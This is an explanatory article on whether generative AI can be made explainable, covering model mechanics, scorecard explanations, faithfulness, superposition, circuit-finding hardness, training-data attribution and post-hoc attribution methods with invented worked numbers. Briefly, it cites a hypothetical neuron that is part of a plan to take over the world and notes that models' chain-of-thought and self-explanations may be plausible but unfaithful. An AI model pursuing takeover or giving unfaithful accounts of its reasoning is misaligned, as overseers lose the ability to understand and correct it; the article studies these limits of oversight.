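# Can generative AI be built to be explainable, and what does interpretability cost?

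## What would count as a true explanation of a generative model?

Generative models are computer programs that learn a probability distribution from very large collections of examples and sample from it to produce new text, images, sound or video. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use one kind, the language model, and many image generators use another, the diffusion model. Training sets billions of numbers, called parameters, and the model computes every output by arithmetic on them, without an engineer writing rules for choosing a word or placing a shadow. Someone who has to act on an output, such as a doctor looking at a suggested diagnosis, will often want to know why the model produced it. Many methods offer an explanation, but it is harder to say what would make that explanation true.

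### How the models generate

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, gives a compact account of the steps. The model first swaps each token of the prompt for a learned list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into every position, a feed-forward step then transforms each position separately, and the layer adds the results to what came in. At the last position the stack ends in a list of numbers $h$, the hidden state, which summarises the latest token in its context. For every token $y$ in the vocabulary the model multiplies $h$ by a learned set of weights $W_y$ to get one score, the logit, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities:

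$$\ell_y = h^\top W_y, \qquad p_y = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The bank turned down the" and, for simplicity, only three tokens can follow: "loan" with a logit of 3, "application" with 2 and "offer" with 1. Their probabilities are then 67, 24 and 9 percent. The program draws one token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. For the largest models of 2025, Press estimates 120 to 160 layers, 400 to 800 billion parameters and one to two trillion multiply-and-add operations per new token. These estimates come from outside the companies, which don't publish the details.

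A diffusion model starts from noise. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes two processes: a forward one, which adds a little random noise to a training image at each step until nothing of the picture remains, and a reverse one, which a neural network learns and which takes the noise away again. To make a new image, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, set out, the program begins with pure noise and repeats

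$$x_{i-1} = \mu(x_i, i) + \sigma_i \epsilon_i$$

where $\mu$ is the current image, rescaled, with a share of the network's noise estimate removed, and $\epsilon_i$ is a fresh dose of random noise. Early steps settle the overall arrangement and later ones the fine detail. The original method typically needs 1,000 steps; newer ones get by with a few. The same recipe serves audio and video, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use a version for text in which masked-out tokens play the part of the noise.

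### A case where explanation works

Credit scoring shows what people usually mean when they ask for reasons. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the classic method, in which the model builder picks a few characteristics (typically eight to fifteen), divides each into ranges, and uses a statistical analysis of past loans to assign points to each range. An applicant's score is the sum of the points.

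Take an invented scorecard with four characteristics and a pass mark of 130. For the share of the credit limit in use, it gives 50 points below 50 percent, 30 points from 50 to 90 percent, and 10 points above that. One applicant comes out like this:

| Characteristic | Applicant | Points | Average points among applicants who just pass | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in two years | One | 35 | 48 | 13 |
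| Share of credit limit in use | 94% | 10 | 36 | 26 |
| Length of credit history | 5 years | 25 | 26 | 1 |
| Credit applications in a year | Two | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Total | | 90 | 132 | 42 |

The lender refuses the loan, and the last column shows the reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the US rule on refusal notices, accepts this way of finding them, which is to name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark. Here those factors are the heavy use of existing credit, then the late payment. Anyone with the card can check this. If the share of credit in use drops below half and nothing else changes, the score rises by 40 points to 130, which is a pass.

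Even so, the reasons depend on the baseline used for comparison. The CFPB also accepts the average over all applicants as a baseline. If that average were 52 points on late payments and 26 on credit in use, the shortfalls would be 17 and 16. The two reasons would then switch order, and both orders would be true relative to their own baselines.

### What changes when the output is a paragraph

Now let the lender feed the applicant's file to a language model and ask for a letter. Out comes a paragraph of 150 tokens.

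The scorecard made one decision, whereas the paragraph took 150 draws, each from a hundred thousand or more candidate tokens and each dependent on all the draws before it. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to a single log-probability for the whole text, but explaining that number would tell us little. If every token had a 67 percent chance, the exact paragraph had a chance of about one in $10^{26}$, and much the same would be true of any other acceptable letter. The question "Why this paragraph?" is too broad to answer. "Why does the letter blame card balances rather than the late payment?" is better, although many different wordings share that property and the model never scores the property itself.

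A generative model also lacks a scorecard's short list of named inputs. Its inputs are all the tokens of the file and the instructions, plus every token already written, and their effects do not simply add up. The effect of the word "not", for example, depends on the words around it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) reports, without endorsing it, the assumption behind heat maps, which colour each part of an input by its importance, that the parts contribute independently. Scorecards are built so that this assumption holds, but there is no reason to expect it to hold in a stack of attention layers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking, where a name counts as support because it appears in both the claim and the evidence. Scores for single tokens cannot express that match.

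The third difficulty is chance. In the three-token example, the model picks "offer" about one time in eleven. An explanation can account for that 9 percent probability, but only a random number distinguishes a run that produced "offer" from one that didn't. An operator can remove the chance by always taking the token with the highest logit, but the other two difficulties remain. Chance is more fundamental in an image generator because the starting noise is itself an input, and no one could cite that noise as a reason for anything.

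### Four questions inside one "why"

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. Suppose the letter contains the sentence "We refused your application mainly because of your card balances." Even if that is why the lender refused the loan, the sentence is not evidence of why the language model wrote it.

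That second "why" can be divided further. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups methods by whether they attribute an output to features of the input, examples in the training data, or components of the model. Madsen and colleagues use a similar list, with human concepts in place of components.

For the input, the natural test is removal. Take out token $i$, run the model again and record how far the logit of the output token falls:

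$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(\mathbf{x}) - \ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

If the logit for "balances" hardly moves when the 94 percent figure disappears from the file, then that figure, taken alone, was not what produced the word. For internal concepts, one asks whether some pattern in the hidden state that responds to debt pushed the logit up, and by how much. Madsen and colleagues write the logit as a sum,

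$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

in which $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever no concept accounts for. It is a scorecard again, with a remainder. Ordinary language models do not come with such a sum, partly because of superposition, the packing of more features into a network's activations than there are dimensions.

The question about training data can be interpreted in two ways. One can look for documents that the model represents much as it represents the output. Madsen and colleagues state explicitly that their method finds this kind of similarity, not causes. Or one can ask which documents would have changed the sentence if they had been missing from training, which requires estimating the result of a retraining that nobody will carry out. The two approaches can give completely different answers. For example, a thousand near-identical refusal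 letters may all resemble the sentence, even though removing any one of them would not change it.

Neither list includes procedure as a separate item, though it is probably what most people mean by "why". The model may have compared the applicant's figures with typical ones, or it may have reproduced the most common reason in refusal letters. Both procedures can produce the same sentence, and a heat map may not distinguish them. Many current models also write out a chain of thought, which is a series of reasoning steps before the answer. This text is sampled output too, so although it looks like a record of the procedure, its match with the computation needs to be tested.

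### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output. This definition of faithfulness is vague when the model is a long series of matrix multiplications, so a working definition has to be testable. Under such a definition, a faithful explanation matches what the model computed and therefore predicts what happens when someone changes the model or the input.

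Madsen and colleagues turn this into two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the explanation's predicted change in the logit to match the change in a new run to within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, requires the test to use only the kinds of change that the model was trained to handle. The scorecard meets the first condition with a tolerance of zero, since the predicted and actual changes were both 40 points. But it can fail the second. If a tester deletes the share of credit in use from a card that has no row for "missing", the new total is meaningless. Similarly, if a tester blanks out a token in the input to a language model that was not trained on blanks, the change in output may be due only to the strange input.

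Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers cannot judge by looking whether an explanation is true to the model, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make good decisions without being true. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflected what had influenced the model. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning how much an explanation helps with a user's goal, as a third property to measure separately.

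An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who believes such an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes a doctor who accepts one for a diagnosis and chooses the wrong treatment. It also argues that the training of language models favours plausibility when they explain themselves.

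### Explained afterwards, or built to be read

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model that a separate method produces after training. It usually explains a black box, which Rudin defines as a model that is either too complicated for any person to follow or kept secret by its owner. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which is built so that people can directly read specified parts of its computation, or all of it in the case of a scorecard.

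For language models, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) propose a sharper test in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*: the readable parts must lie on the path that computes the output, so that changing them changes the output. Some designs pass only partly, because they let information bypass the readable parts through a side channel to protect performance. Madsen and colleagues concede that their guarantee covers only particular questions about an output and that most of the network remains as unreadable as before. Claims of inherent interpretability also need testing. Researchers once considered attention weights inherently interpretable, until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg want such claims tested in the same way as post-hoc methods.

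Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. Rudin uses "explainable" only for black boxes with a second model attached, and "interpretable" only for models with a constrained form. Gao and colleagues write "intrinsic" where others write "inherent". From here on, "interpretable" describes a model built so that people can read stated parts of it. "Explainable" is broader and describes any model whose outputs someone can explain faithfully, by whatever method.

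There are roughly four positions on explaining generative models. The most pessimistic is that nobody can explain them faithfully, because an account short enough to read must leave out nearly all of the computation. Rudin, writing about high-stakes prediction, argues that post-hoc explanations mislead and that people should build interpretable models instead, and Madsen and colleagues extend this approach to language models. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and would accept partial explanations that are faithful enough to be useful for a given task or kind of input. The fourth position is that the lender should check several thousand of the model's letters against the scorecard and count how many give the wrong reason, rather than demand an explanation.

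## Why do deep generative models resist faithful explanation?

The claim that nobody can faithfully explain a generative model rests on five separate arguments. They concern how networks store information, how long a true explanation would be, whether a network has only one such explanation, how hard it is to find, and how an output relates to the training data. Some include a theorem, but they need further premises to reach the pessimistic conclusion, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

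### Three features in two dimensions

The feed-forward step in each layer of a language model consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by that activation, to the hidden state. Explanation would be much easier if each neuron responded to one thing. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes some disappointing early results. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found single neurons in image models no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, and in 2020 Geva and colleagues counted about 3.6 identifiable patterns for each neuron they examined in a small language model.

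Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered an explanation and built small networks in which they could study it completely. Suppose a network has to keep track of three features of a loan file (heavy debt, late payments and job loss) but has only two numbers to store them in. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

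To store a file, the network adds up the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength $a$. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the stored pair by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds the results. For debt this gives

$$h \cdot d_1 = a_1 - 0.5\,a_2 - 0.5\,a_3$$

so the reading for debt also picks up late payments and job loss.

| Features in the file | Stored pair | Debt reading | Late payment reading | Job loss reading |
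|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Late payments | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Debt and late payments | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is present, a later neuron that treats negative numbers as zero recovers it exactly. If two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and a file with all three looks the same as a file with none. Neither stored number represents a single feature. The first is 1 for debt and −0.5 for either of the other two features.

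Training can still favour this arrangement if the features are rare. If each is present in 1 percent of files, independently of the others, only about three files in 10,000 contain more than one, so the network can store three features in the space of two with very little interference. If each is present in half the files, half the files contain more than one and the arrangement is useless. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that researchers have mostly studied superposition under these idealised conditions, with rare and uncorrelated features. In real files, debt and late payments tend to occur together, so a network might do better to place their directions close to each other, and the overlap would then reflect a real pattern among borrowers.

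As an argument against explanation, superposition goes like this:

1. A network needs many more features than it has neurons.
2. It therefore packs unrelated features into the same neurons, in one of many equally good arrangements.
3. A faithful explanation has to say which parts of the model produced an output, and what those parts respond to.

Nobody can explain an output by pointing to neurons. Explaining it would first require decomposing the network with a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, which may make its own errors.

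In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued against the second premise, which he had helped to establish. The famous example of that premise was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

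Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, each neuron in the smaller versions should have responded to more unrelated things. Instead, the neurons became coarser, with one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. Changing the architecture, while keeping the size and training data the same, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99 or 100 percent. These results are the best evidence in the essay because they contradict a prediction of the superposition explanation. But InceptionV1 only classifies images, and the evidence on generative models is weaker.

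That evidence comes mainly from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata's team counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be one job that has branched. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then expanded to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a stricter auditor might call a second job.

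IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, objects to many readers' comparison of the essay's figure with the one from Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI, which found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. The two figures are not directly comparable, but there is a closer comparison for GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata's new estimate for that model is about 70 percent, based on a random sample of 500 neurons. Sampling error on 500 neurons is only a few percentage points, so nearly all the remaining doubt is about what counts as "one main meaning".

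In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap get around part of this problem by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another open model, fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

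Even if every neuron had only one function, the contributions of different neurons would still overlap in the hidden state. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, all of which write into hidden states of 1,600 numbers, and a space of that size has room for at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. The new evidence makes it reasonable to explain an output at least partly through neurons, but reading a concept directly from the hidden state would still involve interference from other concepts.

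### An explanation shorter than the model

The second argument applies to every method of explanation, including one based on perfectly readable neurons. Suppose an explanation $E$ is precise enough to predict the model's output for every possible input. A short fixed program that applies the explanation would then reproduce the model. Let $K(f)$ be the length of the shortest program that reproduces the model $f$, and let $c$ be the length of the program that applies the explanation. Then

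$$|E| + c \geq K(f)$$

because the two together are a program that reproduces $f$, and no such program is shorter than the shortest one. Any explanation shorter than $K(f) - c$ must be wrong about at least one input.

The conclusion that people cannot have faithful explanations also requires that people can only read short explanations and that $K(f)$ is enormous for generative models. The first premise is safe. The second is probably true, but the number of parameters does not establish it. A model with 400 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 6.4 trillion bits, or about 270 million pages of text, but a network of that size could have learned only to add two numbers, which a few lines describe completely. There is also no general method for computing $K(f)$. Better support comes from the facts that models can reproduce. If a model correctly answers a billion yes-or-no questions whose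 answers follow no pattern, an explanation that predicts all of those answers cannot be much shorter than a billion bits, or about 40,000 pages.

But hardly anyone needs an account of the whole model. Suppose someone wants to know why a refusal letter cites card balances rather than the late payment. The applicant's file contains ten facts, and a tester can leave out any combination of them because the model was trained on files with such gaps. There are then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions of the file. A table recording whether the logit for "balances" is higher than the logit for "late" in each version predicts this behaviour perfectly. Its 1,024 yes-or-no entries take up 128 bytes, however large the model is. The table is faithful for the files it covers. It gives little insight by itself, though a short rule may summarise it.

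The reply works only because the range is small. Forty facts would make about a trillion versions, and nobody could list all the prompts that users might type. This limit matters most to people who want to show that a model will never do something. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. A correct description of the neuron on ordinary text would not reveal this. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who has suggested that much of what is inside networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

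The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one error, but researchers can measure how many there are and how much they matter. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Qwen model. On every run, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in its expert modules to zero, and the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9 percent. They then had AI agents briefly describe what each neuron they studied does. Using only that description, a judge model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

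In a harder, causal test, the team switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back the strong activations that the description predicted. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. So a short description loses roughly a quarter of a neuron's effect, even on strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. Explaining a whole paragraph would need many such descriptions at once, and their errors might cancel or accumulate.

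### Two true accounts of one network

Explanations of a single behaviour face another difficulty, since there may be several of them. Suppose one neuron's activation $n_1$ tracks debt, another's, $n_2$, tracks late payments, and the logit for "balances" is $3n_1 + n_2$. With $n_1 = 2$ and $n_2 = 1$, the logit is 7, and debt supplies 6 of it. Now define $u = n_1 + n_2$, for credit trouble in general, and $v = n_1 - n_2$, for the excess of debt over lateness. Then

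$$\ell = 3n_1 + n_2 = 2u + v$$

Here $u$ is 3 and contributes 6 of the 7. In the first account the main reason is debt, and in the second it is credit trouble in general. Both accounts are exact for every input. No experiment on the logit can favour one over the other, because they are the same function written two ways.

An explanation can still be true relative to a stated list of parts, just as the order of the scorecard's reasons could be correct for a stated baseline. There is also some reason to prefer one list to another. Each neuron applies a nonlinear step, such as turning negative numbers into zero, to its own activation and to nothing else. The network never does this to $u$ or $v$, which is some reason to choose the neurons as the parts. There is much less reason to prefer any one list for the hidden state, because the layers mostly add to it and multiply it by weights.

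In practice, researchers do use competing lists. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features that sparse autoencoders produce, so sparsity is no reason to prefer the autoencoder's features. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams who used autoencoders to map the features of the same model also reported different results.

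Other conflicts come from too little testing. A network might have one detector for "94%" and another for the phrase "close to the limit", either of which is enough to produce the word "balances". If every test file contains both, a tester who keeps only the first detector reproduces the model's behaviour, and so does one who keeps only the second. The first will report that the model uses the figure, and the second that it uses the phrase. A few files with only the figure or only the phrase would show that both reports are incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give a related warning about probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. A probe can show that information about debt is present without showing that the model uses it.

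Two language models may write equally accurate letters in different ways, so an explanation that is true of one can be false of the other. A lender that replaces its model therefore has to test its explanations again, even if the new model is just as accurate. This adds work, but it does not prevent anyone from explaining the model in use.

### The search for the smallest circuit

Even if everyone agreed on a model's parts, they would still have to find the ones that matter. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that carries out one task, and the smallest circuit is usually the easiest to read. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons have about $10^{92{,}476}$ subsets, too many to test one by one. The proof that the search is hard needs more than this count, since a navigation program can quickly find the shortest of a vast number of routes.

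A toy network has three detectors, each of which responds to certain loan files, and it outputs "refuse" whenever at least one detector responds. It refuses all six test files.

| Detector | Files it responds to |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 3, 5 |
| C | 2, 4, 6 |

The task is to find the fewest detectors that still refuse all six files. B and C together are enough. A natural method is to keep adding the detector that refuses the most remaining files, but this picks A first and then still needs both B and C for files 5 and 6, so it uses three detectors instead of two.

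This is the set cover problem. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that deciding whether a cover of at most a given size exists is NP-complete. One can turn any set cover problem into a network of this kind, so a fast method that always found the smallest circuit would also solve every set cover problem fast. No such method exists unless P = NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

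The result concerns the worst case, and researchers have several ways to cope with it. The circuit with all three detectors is longer than the one with two but just as faithful. For set cover with 1,000 test files, the simple method uses at most about seven and a half times the minimum number of detectors. This guarantee doesn't apply to networks whose parts can cancel one another, as they can in language models. But trained networks may be much easier than the worst case. Nobody has shown that they resemble the hard cases, and Arora and colleagues built a working pipeline that locates causal circuits among a language model's neurons.

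Circuits are also hard to check, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5{,}000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Testers can run only a tiny fraction of them, so passing the tests supports an explanation for inputs similar to those tested, but much less for others.

### Where an image came from

The remaining argument is about training data, and its main evidence comes from image generators. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, a study in *Nature Communications*, ask how much a generated image would change if part of the training data had been missing. They call the part that they remove a unit. It can be one picture or, for example, every picture by one artist. If $x$ is the original image and $x_{-u}$ is the image that the model produces without unit $u$, the counterfactual radius is the largest change that removing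 any one unit can cause:

$$CR(x) = \max_u \, d(x, x_{-u})$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two images. If the radius is small, no single unit mattered much.

Earlier researchers only approximated $x_{-u}$ because retraining for each missing picture would take far too much computation. Dai and Gifford instead built each generator as an ensemble of smaller models. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, describes the principle of training different pieces of the model on different parts of the data. Maier (2026) explains in *When the AI Echoes No Single Voice* that the generator averages the outputs of its pieces. To remove a picture, one switches off every piece trained on it. The removal is exact because the remaining pieces were trained without that picture.

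MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) reports an experiment with 24 ensembles, trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections, including photographs of celebrities and works of art. The team also trained 24 conventional diffusion models on the same data, and the two kinds produced images of about equal quality. The counterfactual radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law. (If the exponent were one half, for instance, a hundred times more data would make the radius ten times smaller.) This was true for differences in both pixels and meaning. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows an image from a model trained on public-domain works by 744 artists, next to the versions the model would have produced without each artist in turn.

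The radius still shrank when Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models in a small-scale test. They ran this test because switching off one piece of an average changes the average only a little, so the design itself could have produced the result. One picture is also a smaller share of a large collection than of a small one, but the effect remained when they kept the removed share constant.

Their argument has two premises. The first is that removing any one unit from a large training set changes the model's output very little. The second is that if removing a unit changes nothing, that unit isn't responsible for the output. It follows that for many images, the question "Which picture did this come from?" has no answer, even with better tools.

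The experiments support the first premise well, up to the sizes tested. The second premise is open to an old objection about redundant causes. If the training data contain two copies of a picture and the model reproduces it, removing either copy changes nothing because the other remains, yet the output is plainly a copy. The thousand near-identical refusal letters raise the same problem. Removing all of an artist's work deals with copies within that work, but not with hundreds of imitators. Finding the influence of a shared style requires removing all the work in that style. *GUDA* describes a way to estimate this influence by briefly training an existing model further to imitate one that never trained on that work.

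Looking for similar pictures can work when a model copies directly, but Maier reports that with large training sets the nearest match is often a false attribution. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) judge existing attribution methods too unreliable for practical use and propose a better approximation. The law professor James Grimmelmann told MIT that courts will need other ways to assess copying in copyright cases.

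The study still leaves room for some faithful explanations of image generators. For example, "No single artist's work made a noticeable difference to this image" is a faithful answer, although it will disappoint an artist who hoped to be paid. It remains an open question whether the same is true of large language models.

### Proved, measured and conjectured

The proofs rule out any exact account of a whole model that is shorter than the model's shortest description. Unless P = NP, they also rule out a fast method that always finds the smallest circuit. None of them rules out a faithful explanation of one specified behaviour over a specified range of inputs. The strongest pessimistic claims, and some of the optimistic ones, depend on the conjectures in the last column.

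| Argument | Proved | Measured | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for at most 1,600 directions at right angles | About 90% of neuron poles in one language model have one main job, by the auditors' own standard | Readable neurons will add up to readable answers |
| Length | An explanation that is too short must be wrong about some input | Short descriptions repair 73% of the repairable damage from switching off a neuron | The shortest exact account of a chatbot is far too long to read |
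| Several explanations | One function can have many exact breakdowns into parts | Neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features | One list of parts is the right one |
| Hardness | Finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard in the worst case | Search methods locate causal circuits in a real language model | Trained networks are as hard as the worst case |
| Origin | No general theorem | Single pictures and single artists matter less as training sets grow to 160,000 images | The same holds for commercial image generators and for language models |

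## Are explanations made after the fact faithful?

A faithful explanation of one behaviour over a stated range of inputs is possible in principle, but people may not get one. Most users see two kinds of explanation: scores for how much each part of the input mattered, and reasons the model writes itself. Testers can check both kinds by changing the input and running the model again, and both have often failed.

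### Four ways to score an input

Suppose the applicant's file mentions card debt twice, as "94%" and as "close to the limit". A tester runs the language model on all four versions of the file and records the logit for "balances" (the numbers are invented).

| Figure in the file? | Phrase in the file? | Logit for "balances" |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 |
| Yes | No | 5 |
| No | Yes | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | 6 |

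Occlusion removes one part at a time from the full file. Removing the figure lowers the logit from 6 to 4, so the figure scores 2. Removing the phrase lowers it from 6 to 5, so the phrase scores 1. These scores add up to 3, although the two parts together raise the logit by 5. The total is too low because each part can partly make up for the loss of the other, and occlusion never removes both.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME makes many copies of the input with random parts missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which copies closer to the original count for more, and presents the coefficients as the explanation. Say the full file has a weight of 1, each file with one part missing a weight of ½, and the file with neither part a weight of ¼. The best fit is then

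$$\ell \approx 1.89 + 2.67\,a + 1.67\,b$$

where $a$ is 1 if the figure is present and 0 if not, and $b$ does the same for the phrase. This formula gives about 6.2 for the full file instead of 6, and 1.9 for the empty one instead of 1. Other weights would give other coefficients.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP adds the parts of the input one by one in every possible order and averages what each part contributes to the prediction.

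| Order | Figure adds | Phrase adds |
|---|---|---|
| Figure first, then phrase | 5 − 1 = 4 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Phrase first, then figure | 6 − 4 = 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 3 | 2 |

For $n$ parts the Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other parts and $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those parts come before $i$. The values always add up to the whole difference between the full input and the empty one, here 5, a property called completeness. With forty parts there are about a trillion sets, so the software has to estimate the values from a sample.

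Gradient methods compute the slope of the output instead of removing parts of the input. The slope is how fast the output would change if one of the input numbers moved by a tiny amount. (For text, these are the numbers in the list that represents each token.) A single backward pass through the network gives all the slopes, so the method takes little compute. But a slope can be a poor guide to larger changes. The scorecard from the credit example gives 10 points for any use of the credit limit above 90 percent, so at 94 percent the slope is zero, even though a drop below half would add 40 points. Madsen and colleagues point out that gradients are a good substitute for removal only if the model is close to linear over the range the user cares about, and ordinary training does not encourage that. A variant, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a path from some baseline input to the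 real one, which restores completeness.

So the figure scores 2, 2.67 or 3, depending on the method, and all three calculations are correct. Occlusion measures the effect of deleting the figure from this file, whereas the Shapley value averages over files in which the phrase may be missing too. A user who sees only a coloured bar next to "94%" can't tell which score the bar shows.

### What counts as absent?

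Apart from the plain gradient, all of these methods need something to put in place of a missing part. The choice can decide the answer. Here are three ways to take "94%" out of the full file, again with invented numbers:

| Replacement for "94%" | Logit for "balances" | Score for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| "30%" | 2 | 4 |
| "91%" | 6 | 0 |
| A blank | 7 | −1 |

The figure is decisive, irrelevant or counts slightly against the word, depending on the row. The first two rows at least correspond to questions somebody might ask: why did the model write "balances" for someone at 94 percent when it would not have at 30, or at 91? It is much harder to say what the blank measures. Perhaps the model responds to a gap as if somebody had hidden something, or perhaps the test fails the validity condition. Madsen and colleagues argue that the usual stand-ins (zeros, random tokens and arbitrary masks)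 all fail it.

The problem is milder for tables of numbers, where a tester can replace a value with the average applicant's, but words have no average. Deleting "not" often leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "94%" leaves "uses of her credit limit", which is not a sentence. A developer can train a model on text with some words masked, so that a tester can later mask a word without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. For a model without that training, it is safest to swap in another realistic value and report both values ("94 rather than 30 percent") along with the score.

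### Rudin's objection

Rudin makes a more general objection, starting from an informal version of the length argument. An explanation that agreed with the model on every input would be equal to the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it disagrees with the model in 10 percent of cases, a user who doesn't know which cases those are can't trust it in any case.

I accept the first two steps, though "somewhere" may be far from the case at hand. LIME's explanations, for instance, are meant to hold only near one input. The last step depends on what the user can do. A defendant who receives a printed explanation cannot find out whether it belongs to the bad tenth, but a tester who can run the model can check that case directly.

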